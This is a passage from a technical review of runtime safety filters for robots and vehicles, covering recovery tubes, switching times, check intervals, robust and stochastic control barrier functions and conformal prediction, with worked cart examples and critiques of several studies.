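Sometimes the task sets a deadline for handing over to the recovery action. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) considers a drone that can find its position only where it sees a beacon. In the simplest example, the drone flies at up to 1 m/s along a line that alternates between stretches with and without a signal, each about 3.1 metres long. It may go without a signal for at most 3.1 seconds. An ordinary barrier would confine the drone to its first stretch forever, although it can just cross each gap at full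 speed. The paper's filter lets the drone leave and starts a timer. A barrier preserves the drone's ability to get back to a signal within a fixed time, and the return controller takes over when only that much time remains. This guarantees the return, but avoiding collisions on the way needs a separate constraint.

### The contraction condition and the recovery tube

Berrueta and colleagues quickly test whether recovery would still work by measuring how far the machine is from a trajectory that the recovery controller would follow. They prove that this distance shrinks at a known rate after the switch, a property they call *recoverability*.

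The method uses *contraction theory*, which studies whether neighbouring motions of a system converge. Let F be the dynamics under the recovery controller and A = ∂F/∂x the matrix of its derivatives. A positive definite matrix M, which may vary with state and time, defines how to measure small distances. The contraction condition is

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA ≤ −2γM,

where the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. If it holds, the gap between any two neighbouring motions shrinks at a rate of at least γ. For a constant M and a linear model, this is the earlier condition for an invariant ellipsoid with a rate added.

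The controller that parks the cart 1 metre from the wall is a small example. With e = p − 1 and u = e − v, the disc e² + v² ≤ 1 is invariant, but the distance √(e² + v²) can momentarily stop shrinking. If we instead measure distance by L, where L² = e² − ev + v², then d(L²)/dt = −L², so L shrinks at a rate of exactly γ = 0.5 per second and halves about every 1.4 seconds.

The *recovery tube* contains every state within a distance r of a reference trajectory, which the recovery controller itself must produce. For the cart, the reference is standing still 1 metre from the wall. Engineers must check in advance that the contraction condition holds throughout the tube, that the tube lies inside the constraint set, and that the recovery commands stay within their limits. The cart's tube can have a radius of up to 0.87 before it touches the wall, and the recovery commands inside it never exceed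 1 m/s², half the limit.

Berrueta and colleagues prove that after a switch at time τ from anywhere in the tube,

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) L(τ).

If the recovery dynamics carry every point on the shortest path from the reference to the machine forward for a short time h, each small piece of the path shrinks, and the path's total length is multiplied by at most e^(−γh). The new distance from the reference to the machine cannot exceed this length. The distance is therefore falling at the edge of the tube, so the machine cannot leave.

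A disturbance of size at most d, measured with M, changes the bound to dL/dt ≤ −γL + d. At the edge, where L = r, the right side is not positive as long as

d ≤ γr.

While this robustness condition holds, the machine stays in the tube and its distance from the reference eventually falls to about d/γ or less. If the reference is not quite a trajectory of the recovery controller, its error also counts towards d. For the cart, γr is 0.43 m/s², just above the 0.4 m/s² push from the sloping floor. The cart then comes to rest 60 centimetres from the wall instead of 1 metre.

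### Choosing the switching time

The monitor predicts the task controller's motion and finds the time τ_exit at which it first leaves the tube. It then solves

minimise J(τ)  subject to  now ≤ τ ≤ τ_exit.

The objective J is the sum of the *recovery energy* E = L²/2 at the switch, the difference between E after a short period of recovery and E after continuing the task for the same time, and a penalty for a sudden jump in the command.

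Every switching time τ that satisfies the constraint is safe, because the machine stays in the tube until the switch and the theorem guarantees safety afterwards. If the solver runs out of time and returns a poor answer, the handover may be rougher, but the proof still holds. The restriction to the first exit matters because a predicted trajectory may leave the tube, pass through an obstacle and return.

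A cart that coasts towards a wall at 0.8 m/s from 1.5 metres away leaves its tube after 0.77 seconds, 88 centimetres from the wall. It can switch to the gentle parking controller at any time before that. Full braking could still stop it from 16 centimetres, so the parking controller has to take over 72 centimetres farther from the wall than full braking would.

The monitor can also calculate whether switching would help at that moment. The *contraction insertion gradient*, ∇E · (F_recovery − F_task), is the energy's rate of change under the recovery controller minus its rate under the task controller. If it is negative, switching helps. The shortest path already supplies ∇E, so the monitor does not need the sensitivity equations of a backup CBF.

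### Twenty quadrotor flights

Berrueta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly 12 metres past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle was an ellipsoid with half-widths between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The task controller followed the fastest path as if the obstacle were a ball with a radius of 0.30 metres, while the recovery controller allowed for the full 0.80 metres. Under both controllers, gusts accelerated the quadrotor by up to 0.12 m/s².

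| Filter | Successful flights | Mean time to goal | Mean path length | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBF | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Backup CBF | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.4 m | 23 cm |
| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.3 m | 15 cm |

We can conclude little about CBFs from the plain CBF's twenty collisions, because its barrier protected the 0.30-metre ball, which was smaller than every real obstacle. A filter that correctly enforces the wrong constraints will still let the machine crash. The other two methods were given the true upper limit on the obstacle's size.

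The comparison with the backup CBF is fairer because it used the same task and recovery controllers. The recoverability flights took 22.5% less time on average, but they also passed closer to the obstacle. At the backup CBF's average speed, the shorter path would account for about a third of the time saved, and the rest came from flying faster. The task controller's path led through the real obstacle, so the recovery controller must have flown the stretch past it. The result therefore favours a complete handover over blending two conflicting plans. It doesn't show that a contraction tube is better than other ways of timing the switch, because Berrueta's group did not test Simplex or gatekeeper with the same recovery controller.

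The proof also contributed less to these flights than the success rate suggests. Interval arithmetic over 351,654 cells verified the tubes, but only with γ = 0.14 per second. At that rate the distance halves in five seconds, nearly the whole flight. Some gusts exceeded the limit γr, so the theorem did not guarantee that the quadrotor would stay in its tube, although it did in every trial. In 7 of the 20 flights, the quadrotor reached the edge before the planned switching time, so the monitor switched there, and all seven recovered.

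### A planar model with a known kernel

The quadrotor's tube allowed at most 8 centimetres of deviation. To find larger tubes, Berrueta and colleagues start with an ellipsoid and enlarge it in small steps, bending it with transformations that preserve its volume. At each step, they solve a convex optimisation problem that checks safety at sample points on the boundary. They then check the entire boundary separately and accept or reject the result. The accepted tube can have a complicated shape, but testing whether a state lies in it requires evaluating only one formula.

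This method was tested on an unstable model with two state variables, built so that its viability kernel has an exact formula. After eight steps the tube covered 82.9% of the kernel's area, roughly twice as much as the initial tube. Most of this gain came from choosing a better ellipse before any bending. The best ellipse in the model's original curved coordinates covered about 79%, so the eight bends added less than four percentage points.

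The tube was also 31.7% larger than the backup CBF's region, but that figure depends on how far ahead the backup CBF simulates, which was 1.25 seconds in the comparison. At 2.3 seconds the two areas are equal. With still longer horizons, the backup region would eventually reach 94% of the kernel, more than the tube, according to the formula that Berrueta's group give. A longer horizon requires a longer simulation in every cycle, whereas the tube needs none. The model is also unusually easy, since its commands can act directly on both state variables. On a car or a quadrotor, the recovery controller may not be able to produce the dynamics that the enlarged tube requires.

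This model also showed that the best switch can come well before safety requires it. Under the task controller, the system would have left the tube after 1.71 seconds, but the program set the switch at 0.70 seconds to get a better handover.

### Eight recoveries in the rain

For the third test, the group ran the monitor on a full-size IndyNXT racecar on a wet track in Indiana, at up to 20 m/s. The task controller followed an aggressive racing line and the recovery controller followed a conservative one. The tube limited only the car's sideways distance from the conservative line and the rate at which that distance changed. The limits were 1.41 metres when the distance was steady and 0.82 m/s when the car was on the line.

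The monitor handed over to the recovery action eight times in 30 minutes. In one case, it predicted that the car would cross the threshold for a timely handover 1.68 seconds later and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds ahead. The sideways error peaked below half a metre and then shrank. Berrueta and colleagues calculate a total error by adding the sideways error in metres to its rate of change in metres per second. The median total error across the eight events fell from 0.38 before the switch to 0.04 afterwards.

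This shows that the monitor can run on a real car and that the recovery controller worked in the rain, but the proof covers the car only under strong assumptions. The car's full state also includes its speed, heading and tyre slip. The analysis assumes that the two sideways variables evolve independently of these, which is doubtful on a wet corner. The onboard program estimated the effect of the half-second handover to first order, checked the prediction only at sampled points, and ignored predicted violations that did not recur. The group argue that these approximations affect only the quality of the switch and the margin for disturbances. That is true if the car meets the theorem's conditions, but they report neither a value of γ for the car nor a bound on the disturbances in the rain.

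Eight successes are also a small sample. If one recovery in four failed, eight in a row would still succeed 10% of the time. In the recovery described above, the car used at most half of its energy allowance, so that run cannot show whether the car would have left the track without the switch.

The theorem describes a single, one-way switch, but on the track the car must have returned to the aggressive line at least seven times. Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that a safe return needs its own certified condition, which they leave to future work. Without that condition, a machine could switch back and forth between the two controllers at the edge of the tube.

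### How often the monitor must check

Because a digital filter acts only at intervals, the machine may pass from a safe state to one beyond recovery between two checks.

In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) moves the boundary outwards to compensate. The expanded unsafe set contains every state from which some command and some disturbance could take the machine into the original unsafe set before the next check. This allows for the worst command the task controller could issue during that interval. On the cart, with checks every 0.1 seconds, the worst command at 2 m/s is full acceleration. The cart then covers 21 centimetres and reaches 2.2 m/s, from which it needs 1.21 metres to stop, so the filter must act at 1.42 metres instead of 1. If the next command is known to be coasting, the filter can wait until 1.2 metres.

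Borquez simulated a small robot that drives at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Time between checks | Safe runs, original boundary | Safe runs, expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The expansion clearly helps, but at least 14% of runs still ended in a collision, even though the model and the measurements were exact. Borquez states in a proposition that the method is safe at any interval, but acknowledges in the discussion of the results that it gives no guarantee. The proof covers the interval before the filter takes over. After that, it assumes that the safe controller can change its steering continuously, but in the simulation this controller also had to hold each command until the next check.

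The grid spacing may be another cause. The points were 2 centimetres apart, and with the expanded boundary the median collision went less than 2 centimetres into the obstacle. The spacing might also help explain why the shortest interval had the fewest safe runs. In 0.1 seconds the robot moves at most 3.3 centimetres, so the expansion adds less than two grid cells. Borquez attributes the difference to the larger expansions that longer intervals produce, which give more protection than the task controller makes necessary.

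Berrueta's group handle the gap between checks with a bound on how fast the recovery energy can accelerate. If K is the largest second derivative of E under the task controller, the machine may continue for another h seconds as long as

E + h·dE/dt + Kh²/2 ≤ r²/2.

They claim that no model of the task controller is needed, but this inequality requires some knowledge of how the controller behaves. If a neural network steers more abruptly than K allows, it could take the car out of the tube between checks. A designer could instead calculate K for the most abrupt commands the motors can carry out, which would make the monitor hand over sooner.

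### Proving recovery within a time limit

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, ask a computer to prove that the checks are frequent enough. In one of their examples, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². They define four levels of risk by the car's distance from the crossing:

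- safer: at least v²/16 + 3v
- safe: less than that, but at least v²/16 + 2v
- unsafe: less than that, but at least v²/16 + v
- bad: anything closer.

The recovery controller takes over at the "safe" threshold and hands back control at the "safer" threshold. Using two thresholds prevents the rapid switching between controllers that a single threshold could cause.

The weakest of Nigam and Talcott's three definitions of *sampling-time adequacy* requires that if the car is at "safe" or "safer" at two successive checks, it cannot have been at "bad" in between. *Time-bounded recoverability* requires that the recovery controller always bring the car from "safe" to "safer" within a fixed number of checks, without passing through "bad". They prove that if the checks are adequate and cannot skip the "safe" level, a proof for one recovery covers runs of any length, because every run alternates between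 normal driving and recoveries.

The software searches all permitted speeds and positions for a counterexample. With checks every 0.1 seconds, it proved that the car always recovers within five checks and found a case where four are not enough. A hand calculation for full braking gives the same result. A car at 10 m/s reaches the lower limit of "safe" at 26.25 metres. After 0.4 seconds it is 22.9 metres away and moving at 6.8 m/s, a speed at which "safer" requires 23.3 metres. After 0.5 seconds it has slowed to 6 m/s and counts as "safer", because it is 22.25 metres away and needs only 20.25 metres.

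The search also found a flaw in their first definition of the levels. A car crawling half a metre from the crossing can't get back to "safer", because the levels nearly coincide at low speed. They changed the definition so that a slow enough car always counts as "safer". With the new definition, the car is still guaranteed to recover within five checks if the sensor misjudges the pedestrian's distance by up to 12.5%, but not if the error can reach 33%.

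The proofs were harder for car-following. If the car ahead may brake at 5 m/s², only a recovery controller that always brakes fully gets back to "safer" within two checks. Even then the proof is incomplete, because the software ran for an hour on the sampling condition without producing a result. Both proofs succeeded when the car ahead brakes at no more than 2 m/s².

### When the next command arrives late

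A check made on time can still be useless if the computation that follows takes too long. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a cruise controller that needs 20 milliseconds to compute and verify a new command, while the current one is certified for only another 19. A monitor that checks only whether the current command is safe now passes it, and the new command arrives one millisecond after the certification expires.

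Malik converts the safety margin into time. If h cannot fall faster than α(h) under the current command, the command remains valid for at least

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), from the lowest permitted margin up to h.

For a cart that coasts towards the wall at 2 m/s, the margin p − 1 shrinks at 2 m/s. At 1.3 metres from the wall, the margin is 0.3 metres, so the cart has 0.15 seconds left. In an ordinary CBF, α(h) falls to zero at the boundary and the integral can be infinite, because a filter that keeps updating its commands keeps the margin from reaching zero. Under an old command the margin can reach zero, so α must stay positive here.

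Let Φ be the time for which the current command remains valid, D the longest time that a new command can take, and Δt the time between checks. The scheduler requests a new command when Φ falls to D + 2Δt. One Δt is needed because the monitor may detect this up to one interval late, and the other ensures that the old command is still valid for more than Δt when the new one arrives. If a check finds that Φ is Δt or less, the scheduler switches to the recovery controller. With D = 20 milliseconds and checks every 5 milliseconds, the thresholds are 30 milliseconds for requesting a new command and 5 milliseconds for switching to the recovery controller.

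In a simulated car-following task, schedulers that used only the distance to the car ahead reacted too late and violated the safety limit. Malik's scheduler and one that simulated the car's motion at every check both kept a margin of at least 0.44 metres, but Malik's took 2 microseconds per check, compared with 121 for the other. The benchmark hardly tests the handover, though, because Malik's scheduler requested new commands in only two of the five combinations of delay and checking interval and never had to use the recovery controller.

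The proof also assumes an instantaneous switch to the recovery controller. On the racecar, the switch took about half a second, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres. With this delay, the last command would have to remain valid for half a second longer, so the scheduler would have to start the recovery that much earlier.

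## The worst case: which disturbances and errors the guarantee covers

Suppose the cart's controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, the cart may still accelerate at 2 m/s² during this delay, and its brakes may deliver only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. In the worst case, a cart moving at 2 m/s covers 0.21 metres during the delay and speeds up to 2.2 m/s. It then needs 2.2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.61 metres to stop. The total is 1.82 metres, compared with 1 metre for a cart without these faults.

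The delay alone would add 42 centimetres to the stopping distance and the weak brakes alone 33, but together they add 82, because the weak brakes also have to remove the speed gained during the delay. If the floor also slopes towards the wall, adding an acceleration of 0.4 m/s² throughout, the cart needs 2.49 metres to stop. Every disturbance that the guarantee covers increases the room the cart needs, so a designer has to decide which ones to leave out.

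### Reasonable worst cases on the road

For a speed v, a reaction time ρ, an acceleration a during the delay and a braking rate b, the distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b).

This is also the safe distance from a stationary obstacle in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For a car moving ahead at speed v_f, RSS subtracts v_f²/(2b_max), the distance that car covers while braking to a stop at its maximum rate b_max.

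Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car reacts within 1 second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 56.5 metres. But if the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 81.5 metres. With a gap of 56.5 metres, it would hit the front car at about 14 m/s.

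RSS deliberately leaves such events out. It assumes a *reasonable* worst case, in which other road users may brake hard or react slowly but stay within stated limits. A strict worst case would include any oncoming car swerving across the centre line at the last moment, which would make two-way roads unusable. If another driver exceeds the limits and causes a crash, the automated car is not at fault under RSS. That may be a sensible basis for traffic law, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the car will not crash.

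### The disturbance as an opponent

For physical disturbances such as wind, control engineers often use the strict version within a stated bound. They treat the disturbance as an opponent who wants the machine to fail. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the viability kernel then becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of pursuit games:

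0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) }.

In the worst case for the cart, the disturbance always pushes towards the wall while the controller brakes fully. If the push can reach w̄, the cart needs v²/(2(2 − w̄)) metres to stop. From 2 m/s, that is 2 metres for a maximum push of 1 m/s² and 20 metres for 1.9 m/s².

In the equation, the controller chooses u first and the opponent then chooses the worst w for that u. As at the fork in the cart's track, this order can make a machine unsafe. For example, suppose a current carries a boat towards a weir at 0.5 m/s. The boat's motor can drive it at 1 m/s, but may run backwards. If u is the commanded speed away from the weir and w is 1 or −1 depending on the motor's direction, the distance to the weir changes at a rate of wu − 0.5. If the controller can choose u based on w, it can always move the boat away at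 0.5 m/s. If it must choose u first, the opponent can make any thrust push the boat towards the weir, so the safest choice is to leave the motor off and drift towards the weir at 0.5 m/s.

For the cart and a single wall, the order makes no difference because u and w add. Game theorists call this equality *Isaacs' condition*. It also holds for brakes of unknown strength, because full braking is the best command whatever their strength.

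The game models the boat too pessimistically. A real motor that runs backwards keeps running backwards, so the controller could try one direction briefly and observe the result. In the game, the opponent may change w at any time, which makes such tests useless.

### Robust barriers

A barrier-based filter can allow for the opponent by adding a margin to its condition. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective*, bring the many published versions into one form. For dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + μ, where μ is everything that the model leaves out, a *robust CBF* requires

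∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u − σ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The margin σ must be at least as large as any reduction in dh/dt that μ can cause on the boundary. If the designer knows only that μ has size at most m, σ = m‖∇h‖ is enough. If the disturbance acts through the same channel as the command, with size at most d, σ = d‖∇h · g‖ is enough and is usually smaller. For the cart at 2 m/s with the barrier p − v²/4 and a push of up to 0.4 m/s², the first formula gives a margin of 0.57 and the second gives 0.40.

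To make this barrier robust, the designer has to shrink the region as well as add a margin. With the margin alone, the condition requires 2.4 m/s² of braking on the boundary of p ≥ v²/4, but the brakes can supply only 2 m/s². With h = p − v²/3.2, which gives a smaller region, the condition requires exactly 2 m/s² on the boundary.

Weak brakes are a disturbance that grows with the command. Brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s² when the controller asks for 2 fall short by a quarter of the command, so σ has to grow with |u|. Alan and colleagues prove that, for disturbances in the command channel and unlimited commands, a suitable command exists if this error stays below 100% of the command and the barrier condition holds wherever the command has no effect on h. With a larger error, a stronger command may do more harm than good, as on the boat.

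One test of the idea used a simulated swing, a 30-kilogram mass on a rod about 1.75 metres long. The rod's length changed rhythmically by up to 20%, as if a child were pumping the swing, and a motor had to keep the swing within 30 degrees of vertical. A filter that ignored the pumping let the swing exceed that limit at some rhythms. The robust filter kept the swing within the limit, but it had to allow for an unknown torque of 310 newton-metres plus 40% of its own command. By comparison, the swing's weight exerts about 260 newton-metres at 30 degrees.

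### Input-to-state safety

A robust CBF guarantees nothing about disturbances beyond its bound. *Input-to-state safety* replaces the fixed bound with a region that grows with the disturbance. The filter uses the margin σ = ε‖∇h · g‖², where the designer chooses ε > 0. If a disturbance of size d acts through the command channel, and y stands for ‖∇h · g‖, then

dh/dt ≥ −αh + εy² − yd.

The last two terms add up to −d²/(4ε) at worst, when y = d/(2ε). So h stops falling at the latest when αh = −d²/(4ε), and a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 stays in the larger region

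h ≥ −d²/(4αε).

With α and ε both equal to 1 and a barrier measured in metres, a disturbance of 0.4 can push h no lower than −4 centimetres, and one of 0.8 no lower than −16 centimetres. The designer doesn't need to know d in advance, and a larger disturbance gradually increases the possible violation instead of ending the guarantee. This suits soft limits, such as a preferred distance from a shelf. For a wall, going 4 centimetres too far means a collision, so the designer has to draw the boundary some distance in front of it, and choosing that distance again requires an assumption about d. The actuators also need enough strength in reserve to carry out the filter's commands in the larger region.

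### A tube around the predicted recovery

A backup CBF relies on a simulated recovery, which a disturbance can make wrong. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the predicted path with a tube. If neighbouring states separate at a rate of at most L under the backup controller, a disturbance of size d can take the machine no further than

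(d/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

from the prediction after τ seconds. The filter requires the whole tube to stay in the constraint set and its far end to fit inside the backup set.

The first example is a mass that can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s² and must not cross a line. The backup set contains every state in which the mass has not crossed the line and is not moving towards it. With d = 0.08 and L = 1, the tube has a radius of 0.20 after 1.25 seconds. Without disturbances, a longer simulation always enlarges the region, but with them the region eventually shrinks. After T seconds of braking, the mass's speed away from the line must be at least the tube's radius, so its initial speed towards the line cannot exceed T − 0.08(e^T − 1). This limit is 1.05 m/s when T is 1.25 seconds and peaks at 1.61 m/s when T is about 2.5 seconds. At 4 seconds it is negative, so the filter would not certify any approach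 to the line.

If neighbouring motions converge at a rate k, the tube's radius never exceeds d/k, as in the contraction analysis of recovery tubes. Van Wijk and colleagues used this smaller tube for a simulated spacecraft with a spin limit of 1 rad/s. Under a disturbance of 0.1 rad/s², the spacecraft exceeded the limit several times with the ordinary backup CBF but stayed within it with the robust one.

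The spacecraft example does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions. A steady disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² about either of the two heavier axes, which have a moment of inertia of 12 kg·m², is equivalent to a torque of 1.2 newton-metres. The spacecraft can apply only 1 newton-metre about each axis, so the disturbance can push it out of the backup set, which the proof assumes cannot happen. The simulation did not show this because the simulated disturbance kept changing direction.

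### Estimating the disturbance

The slope of a floor usually changes little from one moment to the next. A *disturbance observer* can therefore estimate its effect by comparing the predicted motion with the actual one. If the cart is predicted to slow at 2 m/s² but slows at only 1.6 m/s², the observer estimates a disturbance of 0.4 m/s². The filter can then compensate for this estimate and keep a margin only for the remaining error.

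If the disturbance never exceeds d and changes at a rate of at most r, an observer with gain k has an error of at most

e^(−kt) d + (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

after t seconds. The first term comes from starting without an estimate, and the second from the observer lagging behind a changing disturbance. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, derive this bound and use it to narrow the tube. They simulated the same mass with a disturbance of 0.08 that changed at 0.016 per second. With a gain of 2 per second, for example, the error bound would fall from 0.08 to below 0.01 in about two seconds. The filter must also allow for changes during the predicted recovery, which add up to 0.02 over 1.25 seconds.

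In the simulation, the mass stayed behind the line and could approach it faster than with the worst-case tube. With the ordinary backup CBF, the mass crossed the line. In a second simulation, a 1-kilogram quadrotor lost its operator's signal and began to fall in a wind that accelerated it sideways at 1 m/s². The filter levelled the quadrotor and applied thrust in time to keep it above the minimum altitude.

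The proof requires exact knowledge of the state and a limit on how fast the disturbance can change. A cart that rolls from a level floor onto a ramp breaks the second condition because the slope changes almost at once. Just after the change, the observer's estimate still describes the level floor. A higher gain would shorten this lag, but Alan and colleagues warn that a high gain can make the machine unstable when there are delays in the control loop.

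Alan's group also reduces the margin by applying the full allowance for the estimation error only on the boundary and multiplying it by e^(−5h) inside. When their swing hangs still, h is 1 and the allowance falls to 0.7% of its full value. The proof still holds because Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary. They compared their filters with an ideal one that was given the exact pumping, using data from 1,000 simulated runs. Even at its best, the worst-case filter's command differed from the ideal filter's by about 10 newton-metres on average. The observer brought the commands closer to the ideal, and the reduced margin brought them closer still. But the group estimated the limit on the rate of change from earlier simulations, so the error bound in this example is also an estimate.

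### The least effort that causes a crash

A bound on the disturbance at each moment allows it to push at full strength forever. This poorly describes a robot that people occasionally bump into, since each push is strong but short. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) therefore limits the disturbance's total effort instead. It defines the *least-effort adversarial potential* J(x) as the smallest total effort that a disturbance needs to make the robot fail from state x while a fixed fallback controller is running.

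For the cart, let the fallback be full braking and let the effort be the total change in speed that the disturbance causes. The cheapest attack is a single shove straight away, because braking makes a crash harder to cause with every moment. The shove must raise the cart's speed to 2√p, the highest speed from which it can stop within p metres, so

J = 2√p − v.

A bound on sudden changes in speed covers some disturbances that a bound on acceleration leaves out, and vice versa. At 1.25 metres and 2 m/s, J is 0.24 m/s, so a shove that adds 0.2 m/s in a hundredth of a second is harmless if the cart then brakes. But the shove's acceleration is 20 m/s², ten times what the brakes can deliver, and no region is invariant if the disturbance may push that hard all the time. The sloping floor adds a total of 0.5 m/s while the cart brakes from 1.25 metres, which is twice J, but the cart still just stops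 in time.

In its simplest form, the filter lets the nominal controller run while J is above a chosen threshold D and switches to the fallback when J falls to D. Suppose the machine failed under this rule. The fallback was then in control from the last moment J equalled D until the failure. By the definition of J, the disturbance must have exerted a total effort of at least D during that time, so a disturbance with a total effort below D cannot cause a failure. In their theorem, So and colleagues limit the total effort over the whole run. But the proof uses only the effort after that last moment, so the machine can withstand any number of separate shoves, each with an effort below D, if J rises above D again between them.

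J is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with reinforcement learning, in which an adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible. They then compared the filter with game-based filters that bound the disturbance at each moment, using 200 random trials for each setting. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to travel 12 metres through five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes swerved towards it. With a low disturbance bound, the game-based filter gave too little protection, and with a high one the robot made little progress. LEAP-CBF achieved a better combination of safety and completed runs than the game-based filter did with any bound tested.

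In a hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had 30 seconds to visit four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it. LEAP-CBF had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to the last waypoint, ahead of the game-based filter. This is good evidence that the total effort is a useful measure of danger. The test doesn't check the theorem, which applies to the exact J, not the learned approximation.

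### Errors in the measured state

A controller has only an estimate of the machine's state. Suppose the cart's sensors can be off by up to 5 centimetres in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed. When they read 2 m/s, the cart may be moving at 2.1 m/s. At that speed, with the delay and the weak brakes, it needs 1.98 metres to stop, so the measured distance must be at least 2.03 metres.

For a general machine, a *measurement-robust CBF* tightens the barrier condition so that it holds for every state the machine might really be in. If x̂ is the estimate and e the largest possible error, the condition is

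∇h · f(x̂) + ∇h · g(x̂)u − (A + B‖u‖)e ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants A and B bound how much the terms of the original condition can change per unit of estimation error. For a robot that follows velocity commands near a flat wall, B is zero, and the margin has the same effect as moving the wall closer by e. Near a round pillar, the direction to the pillar also depends on the robot's position, so the margin has to grow with the commanded speed.

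A single value of e for the whole building makes narrow passages impassable. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025) varies e with how well the sensors cover each area, and computes A and B separately for each grid cell. When the robot gets stuck near obstacles, a supervisor also lowers its speed limit and excludes the steepest of the sampled changes that determine A and B. The table shows how much free width a simulated square robot needed beyond its diagonal, averaged over three runs.

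| Margin | Narrow gap | Cluttered room |
|---|---|---|
| One error bound and fixed constants | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Local error bound, fixed constants | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| Local error bound, local constants and supervisor | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

Most of the improvement came from the local error bound, which preserves the proof as long as the bound is correct. The last step, ignoring the steepest changes, was still necessary because only the third robot reached its goal, but it gives up the strict guarantee. Even when the supervisor ignores none of these changes, the constants come from sampled pairs of points, which may miss the steepest change. None of the robots collided, but with twice the sensor noise, the third robot needed 0.65 metres of extra width and got stuck too.

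The error bound is also less certain than it looks. Van Dolderen models the noise as normally distributed, sets e to three standard deviations and gives the confidence as 99.7%. That figure is correct for one direction, but for a position in the plane, with independent noise of the same size in both directions, the probability is 98.9%. At 50 estimates per second, the error would exceed the bound about every two seconds wherever the noise is at its assumed level. One bad estimate rarely causes a collision, because the next one usually corrects it, but the probability that the bound holds depends heavily on the period it covers.

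### Bounding the probability of failure

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so a worst-case guarantee against it is impossible. A *stochastic barrier function* instead bounds the probability of failure. It is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

expected value of B after the next step ≤ B(x) + c

at every safe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most B(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting state. If c = 0, the bound holds for all time, for the same reason that a gambler with one cent who plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a dollar.

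Suppose a robot moves away from a ledge by 1 centimetre per step on average, but random bumps with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres also shift it in either direction at each step. If the bumps are normally distributed and independent, B = e^(−8p) satisfies the condition with c = 0, where p is the distance to the ledge in metres. A robot that starts 1 metre away falls with probability at most e^(−8), or about 0.03%. If it starts half a metre away, the bound is about 1.8%.

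For a robot that has to hold its position near the ledge, c is positive and the bound grows with the length of the mission. A small probability per step can then add up to a large one. Take a filter that runs ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^288,000 ≈ 25%.

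To keep the chance of failure below 1% per shift, the chance per step must be below about 3.5 in 100 million. Even if failures at different steps are not independent, the chance for the shift cannot exceed the sum of the chances for all steps, which is 28.8%. A guarantee of 99% per step is almost useless at this rate, because the robot would have only a 37% chance of completing the first ten seconds without failure.

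A failure probability also does not measure how bad the failures are. *Conditional value at risk* does, by averaging the loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose two carts each hit the wall in 1% of runs, one at 0.5 m/s and the other at 5 m/s. Their failure probabilities are equal, but over the worst 5% of runs the average impact speed is 0.1 m/s for the first cart and 1 m/s for the second, counting runs without an impact as zero. As the chosen share shrinks towards zero, conditional value at risk approaches the worst-case loss. The drawback is that it depends on the rarest outcomes, for which there is the least data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 test runs is only ten runs.

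### Conformal prediction

Stochastic barriers require a probability distribution, which engineers often do not know. *Conformal prediction* derives a margin from test runs instead. An engineer records the largest model error in each of 99 runs and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. In a new run, the largest error stays within this margin with at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution.

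This requires the runs, including the new one, to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The number of runs also limits the confidence. The engineer needs at least 999 runs to get a finite margin at 99.9% confidence, and nearly a million to limit the failure probability to one in a million.

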